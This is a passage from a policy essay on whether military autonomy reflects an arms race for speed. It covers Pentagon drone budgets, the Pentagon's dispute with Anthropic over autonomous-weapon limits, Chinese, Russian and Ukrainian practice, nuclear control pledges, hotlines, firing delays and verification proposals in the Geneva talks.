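The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has the most striking budget. It took over from Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that Replicator posed immense technical and staffing problems. The group's budget was $225 million, and for 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Congress has to approve that money, and part of the increase may come from absorbing drone programmes that the armed services previously ran.

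Even a fully funded request would be weak evidence of who approves each attack, because a person can approve every strike by a very expensive fleet, while a software update could put a cheap one in automatic mode. But budgets do give some indication of future pressure for autonomy. If a tenth of the money bought drones at $50,000 each, the United States would have 108,000 of them. CSIS found that each drone mission in Ukraine took three to six people, so flying a tenth of those drones at once would take between 32,000 and 65,000 people. The military will want more autonomy for a fleet that large, whether or not its enemy is fast.

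### Missiles, swarms and Anthropic

Short engagement windows became a political argument in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary who later spoke of having 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile, questioned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about these restrictions. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them.

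Accounts of the answer conflict. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence. The draft contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. At a meeting with Hegseth on 24 February 2026, Amodei said again that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. By then, the two sides no longer seemed to disagree about that use.

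Michael later gave a similar account of their talks about drone swarms. He said the company offered exceptions as he raised new scenarios, but that this couldn't work because he couldn't foresee every use. A Pentagon official made the same complaint to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The Pentagon wanted a contract that covered all lawful uses. Amodei publicly opposed fully autonomous weapons, saying current AI models weren't reliable enough, but he did not rule them out for good.

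The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February and then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) interprets the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Next Web's report *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this clause to the dispute.

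Michael's missile scenario was a poor test of the contract, although he was right that a commander can't telephone a supplier during an attack. Specialised fire-control software already handles interceptions, and a language model would be an odd choice for this. Directive 3000.09 also exempts most supervised defences from senior review. The scenario supports an exception that Anthropic says it had offered. It is a much weaker argument for permitting every lawful use, which could include swarms that look for targets on their own.

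### China, Russia and Ukraine

At the United Nations, China has supported banning some autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One condition is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so an interceptor with an off switch would be legal, as would most swarms. At home, however, China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as the coming form of war and accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers. The American analyst Elsa Kania found in 2017 that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with the speed of machines. This is the closest Chinese parallel to American worries about speed, but it comes from military writers and isn't official policy.

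Russia and China have reacted more directly to American missile defence. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called Golden Dome deeply destabilising, partly because it would combine a shield with the means to destroy missiles before launch. This is the old fear that a defence will protect an attacker from retaliation. It concerns what the shield could stop, so it would apply just as much if a person approved every shot.

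In Russia's war with Ukraine, jamming has been a stronger reason for autonomy than reaction time. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as able to find and attack targets where its operators can't reach it by radio. In 2023, Ukraine's minister for digital technology, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous attack drones a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Each side clearly copies the other, mainly in building cheap drones and finding ways to keep them flying when the radio link fails.

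### Is this an arms race for speed?

In an arms race for speed, we would expect each side to cite its rival's faster decisions as a reason for automating, and then to spend accordingly. The table gives a rough judgement for each country.

| Country | Main reasons officials give | Do they cite a rival's faster decisions? | Does spending follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rivals' autonomous weapons, cheap drones, slow purchasing | Sometimes, mostly about hypersonic missiles | A huge request, mainly justified by numbers and cost |
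| China | American military power and missile defence | Some military writers do | No published figure for autonomy |
| Russia | Ukrainian drones, jamming, American missile defence | Rarely | Yes for drones, unknown for autonomy |
| Ukraine | Russian numbers, jamming, too few people | Rarely | Yes for drones and interceptors |

By this test, there is a race in drones and another between missiles and defences. The evidence for a race to remove human approval is much weaker. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This reason is conditional and doesn't depend on speed. The statement could still start a race, because China might take it as a sign of intent and prepare accordingly.

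Cheap drones would explain much of the recent spending even if there were no race for speed. A defender who fires missiles costing millions at drones costing tens of thousands will run out of money or missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Jamming and shortages of trained crews are also reasons to automate. Autonomy has advanced furthest where radio links fail or one person has to look after many drones. If faster enemy decisions were the main driver, it should have advanced furthest where automated forces fight each other directly.

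Contractors have an interest in making autonomy sound urgent and available, and Just Security warns that they will describe their products in whatever terms win orders. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A rival planner who believed the marketing would prepare for a faster weapon than the one in use.

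The danger is still real, because governments can build the hardware for cost reasons and switch on automatic mode years later, in a crisis, out of fear that the other side has already done so. Budgets and directives would give little warning of this.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine's mistake can't start a nuclear war if every missile launch requires a person's order. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a person in the loop for such decisions, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

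The main objection to such a promise is that it covers only the last step. A president with five minutes to decide and only an AI summary of the warning data would still count as being in control. Nobody can check compliance, because neither country will let the other inspect its command systems. The statement has some value as a shared standard, and neither government gave up much by making it, because neither had announced a plan to do otherwise.

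Wider agreement has proved harder. In late 2025, more than 110 states voted at the United Nations for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The Senate's draft defence bill would make the American promise binding in US law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the bill leaves out a stricter proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

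### Could automatic retaliation buy time?

The Soviet Union tried to gain time by automating part of its retaliation with the Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

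Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway does not need to launch on warning and can wait to see whether any warheads land. In Ellsberg's terms, such a system also raises the harm an attacker must expect. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred an American attack. Its sensors might also have misread an accident or a single explosion during a crisis, leaving the bunker crew to decide whether to launch without being able to consult anyone.

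In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based equivalent of Perimeter for the United States, because they thought faster and stealthier weapons would soon leave a president too little time. Their system would detect an attack and direct a response that the president had chosen in advance. If it responded to warnings instead of actual explosions, it would lack Perimeter's main advantage, because a false alarm could trigger it. The United States also has missile submarines that can retaliate days later, so better communications with them would be a safer way to gain time. Outsiders could not verify the limits on either kind of system, so they would have to take a government's word that people still made the decision.

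### Hotlines and launch notices

A hotline lets leaders ask whether an attack was intended before they respond. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged the May 2025 ceasefire by phone. Such calls can lengthen the decision window, but they take too long to help when the engagement window is only seconds.

The usual objection to hotlines is that the other side may not answer or may lie. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defense secretary. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not warned it through the hotline. A test can show that a line works, but not that an official with real information will answer it in a crisis.

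Launch notices are easier to verify because satellites can be used to check whether a launch matches its announcement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce their long-range missile tests. Such notices work only if they reach the people watching the radars. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russian radar crews. A similar notice for large drone exercises would take little effort, though a government could also use an announced exercise to disguise an attack.

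### Limits on automatic mode

Governments could allow automatic fire only in certain places, for a limited time or against certain targets. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or request further input. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits of this kind for all countries. Keeping automatic fire away from civilian air routes and disputed borders would leave fewer targets within range that could be hit by mistake.

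A fast missile may arrive where the rule forbids automatic fire, so commanders would insist on an exception for self-defence. A ship's danger zone also moves with it. The larger difficulty is that a rival can see where a ship is but not which mode it is in.

Rules about visible behaviour avoid part of this problem. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the United States, China and other Pacific navies adopted in 2014, advises ships not to point weapons or fire-control radars at each other. Such a rule could break the loop in which a ship's radar provokes an aircraft's radar and the ship then opens fire. The aircraft's crew can usually detect a violation at once, but proving it to anyone else is harder. In December 2025, Japan accused Chinese carrier aircraft of directing their radar at Japanese fighters, which China disputed.

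### Minimum delays

The five-second delay proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would give a person at least a chance to object. The proposal exempts interceptors, which avoids the worst outcome, losing a ship to a missile during the delay. Five seconds is still less than the roughly seven seconds that drivers could use.

A delay slows an exchange between automated forces but doesn't necessarily stop it. In the earlier example, where every shot provokes three in reply, five-second rounds bring the exchange to 81 shots in the fourth round, after 20 seconds. If a compulsory pause doubles the length of each round, the exchange reaches only its second round, of nine shots, in the same time. It still keeps growing until a person uses the extra time to end it. A rule that cut replies to fewer than one per shot would end the exchange without intervention, so limiting which systems may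 return fire looks more useful than limiting how soon they may do so.

A government can check its own delays by inspecting the software and its logs, but a rival can't, so each side would suspect the other of cheating. Delays of hours before a government widens a war would be easier to observe, because the rival could see whether an attack came that night.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and met there again in March 2026. Many want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. About 30 countries have called for a complete ban, which the United States doesn't support. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a result. In July 2026, an article in Just Security attributed much of the lack of progress to disagreement over definitions. The group holding the talks was due to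 report to a review conference in November, and does not appear to have produced binding rules.

A treaty could reduce the danger by banning weapons that choose new targets without supervision. But the talks have focused on protecting civilians and keeping people accountable, and much less on crisis stability. A treaty written for those purposes might still let two supervised forces fight each other at machine speed, provided they aimed only at equipment. The Congressional Research Service also counts 58 states that have endorsed a voluntary 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI, but the declaration does not oblige them to let anyone inspect their weapons.

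Verification is the hardest part, because the same drone can be legal with one version of its software and illegal with another. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record who approved an attack and what that person saw, and the state would give an international body a coded fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but if the state later released the record, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been altered. A dishonest government could still fake the approval at the time or claim that the weapon had been lost. The method also couldn't stop a drone from firing, because the record would be checked only afterwards. But it could help a government show within hours that an attack was a machine's mistake and not ordered, if its rival was willing to wait that long before retaliating.
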